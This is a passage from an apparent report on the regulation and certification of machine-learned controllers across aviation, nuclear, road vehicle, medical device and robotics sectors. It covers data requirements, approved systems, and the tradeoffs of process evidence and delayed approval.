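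Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must declare the system's accuracy, guard against data poisoning and, if the system continues to learn in use, keep biased outputs from feeding back into its training. Back-up systems can provide some of the robustness. The Article sets no numerical limits, so these have to come from standards or sector rules.

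The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. For aircraft, the relevant date is when the Commission adopts the amended aviation rules.

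The supporting standards are late too. Developers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, was still a draft at the end of 2025. An international series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, has been available since 2024. Developers can use its definitions and measures in the meantime, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

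### Nuclear plants: existing rules and a set of principles

Nuclear operators must already show that they control the risks of any equipment they install. The 2024 paper by the three regulators adds principles for AI, but states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a system, the other two need not accept a similar one.

The paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently of people they act. The most demanding group includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, where a failure could be serious and people may not have time to check the output. For that group, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the effects of its failure.

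The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. An operator could not easily use random testing to bound this probability, because it can seldom show that its test cases for a rare plant emergency are a random sample of real emergencies. The regulators therefore suggest that confidence may have to come from the surrounding design, such as conventional equipment that limits the AI's outputs to a safe range.

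Later work has done little to change this. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Its newer project with French and German organisations is about software that analyses written event reports. That may help regulators learn from incidents, but it sets no data requirements for a controller.

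### Road vehicles: binding rules for the vehicle, voluntary standards for the data

Rules for road vehicles differ most in when the regulator becomes involved. In countries that use UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else, and a 2022 EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles. Under both, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the vehicle, but neither regulation specifies what a training dataset must contain. A broader UN regulation for automated driving was in draft at the start of 2026.

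In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which tests how well an automated system drives. Manufacturers must report certain crashes, and regulators can order recalls. The National Academies committee observes that the FAA usually gets involved early in a system's development, and NHTSA more often near the end. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

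The detailed advice on learned components is in voluntary documents. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as built but misses people without vests. Engineers who follow it check for known dangerous situations and try to discover unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to the AI itself, including how datasets are collected, checked and maintained. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

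SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) surveys test methods but has no mandatory requirements. In some places, a manufacturer could therefore meet the binding rules without showing anyone a data specification, although a customer or insurer might still ask for one.

### Medical devices and industrial robots

In both the United States and the EU, the law requires someone other than the manufacturer to review the evidence for most medical devices that carry significant risk before they are sold. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe how they collected and labelled their data, keep the test data independent of the training data, and show that the device works for the different groups of patients who will use it. The guidance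 was still a draft at the end of 2025. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who departs from it has to satisfy the reviewers in another way.

The FDA's most distinctive tool is the predetermined change control plan, which US law has explicitly allowed since 2022. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

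For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining of a sepsis alarm on records from new hospitals, as long as the alarm still detects at least 90 percent of cases. Each new version would need fresh test patients, because using the same patients to pick the best of many versions would overstate how well the chosen version works.

Industrial robots come under machinery law. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and requires an outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA regulates robots through its general standards.

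### The data evidence in each sector

| Sector | Data evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA) | Data that represent the operational domain; traceable sources; independent datasets; checked labels | Proposed rule |
| Aviation (ED-324/ARP6983) | Data quality requirements derived from the needs of the whole system | Draft voluntary standard |
| Nuclear (US, UK, Canada) | Proof that the data are adequate; effects of bias, uncertainty and artefacts on safety | Principles only |
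| Road (ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448) | Management of datasets throughout their life; a search for known and unknown dangerous situations | Voluntary standards |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Collection and labelling methods; independent test data; results by patient group | Guidance, partly draft |
| Several sectors (EU AI Act, Article 10) | Origin, preparation, assumptions, gaps and biases; relevant and representative datasets | Binding law, with requirements postponed |

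The nuclear entry is the least specific, and an operator would have difficulty knowing when it had provided enough. None of the entries clearly requires a count of the examples in which a suspected cue appears without its usual answer, which the tractor's developers needed most.

### What regulators have approved

Regulators have approved systems with learned parts, but mostly where the learned part has a narrow task. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and recommends either seeing a specialist or retesting in a year. It does this without a doctor interpreting the image, but it does not work in closed loop. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those without. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis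 of the eye disease, and it specifies the camera.

The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, comes closer to a learned controller. It starts from the user's weight and adjusts its dosing to their glucose readings. It is only partly learned, because engineers designed the control method and the data tune it. It keeps adapting in use, which EASA's proposal would not allow in an aircraft.

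In 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157 to drive on motorways in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. Germany later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Drive Pilot almost certainly uses trained networks to interpret camera images, but the approval is for the whole system within those limits. Similarly, California's permits allow Waymo to run driverless cars in stated areas but do not certify the networks inside them.

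No learned controller appears to have regulatory approval for a safety function in a certified airliner or a nuclear reactor. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems in which humans and AI share the work, or in which AI acts but people can override it. He said it expects none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

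### Whether process evidence shows safe behaviour

Much of the evidence in these frameworks describes how developers worked. Critics object that a careful process can still produce a dangerous controller, as happened with the ACAS Xu prototype. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar doubt, so they prefer guards outside the network.

The SAE and EUROCAE committee replies in part that its draft is also based on performance, because a trained model must meet stated thresholds before use. The nuclear regulators add that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems, because they have too many internal states. Process evidence then serves a separate purpose, which is to show whether the test result is meaningful. In the tractor example, the collection log revealed a fault that 6,000 tests had missed.

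How much an audit helps depends on rates that nobody has measured. Suppose 20 of every 100 controllers submitted contain a serious shortcut, and a data audit rejects 15 of these along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 77 that pass, 5 are faulty, which lowers the share of faulty controllers from 20 percent to 6.5 percent. If tests that change suspected cues then catch 4 of the 5, the share falls to 1.4 percent. But if the audit and the tests miss the same cues, the tests might catch none. Regulators could estimate these rates by planting known shortcuts in trial datasets and counting how many the auditors find. Until someone does that, a clean audit can support the test results but is a poor reason to skip the tests.

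### Whether the rules would keep out safer systems

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose human drivers in some service cause 100 deaths a year and a learned controller would cause 60. Then 40 more people would die each year that a regulator waits for more evidence. This objection is partly justified for the draft aviation standard, because its ceiling at level C applies however well a system performs. An applicant with a better system for a more critical function would have to agree with the authority on another method.

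Regulators leave some room for such systems. EASA accepts that some uses of AI demonstrably improve safety, and it wants assurance effort to match the risk, but it will not lower the safety level it expects. The nuclear regulators give the example of AI that replaces workers at a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The risk of the AI damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing the workers' radiation dose.

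The objection also assumes that we know the controller would cause only 60 deaths. That figure comes from data, and a gap shared by the training and test data would make it wrong. If there is a 30 percent chance that an undiscovered shortcut would raise the number to 200, the expected number of deaths is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102, slightly more than the human drivers would cause.

A limited introduction would be better than either full approval or refusal. If the controller first drives 5 percent of the service for a year, we would expect 3 deaths if it is sound and 10 if it has the shortcut. The chance of seven or more deaths would be about 87 percent with the shortcut and 3 percent without it, so the trial would probably reveal the fault. But people would die in what amounts to an experiment, and most of them would never have agreed to take part. The National Academies committee wants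 manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use. It also proposes that developers submit their plans to something like the review boards that oversee medical research on people. Such a board could set the number of deaths or injuries at which a limited introduction must stop, and could require the company to count near misses as well, which would reveal a fault sooner.
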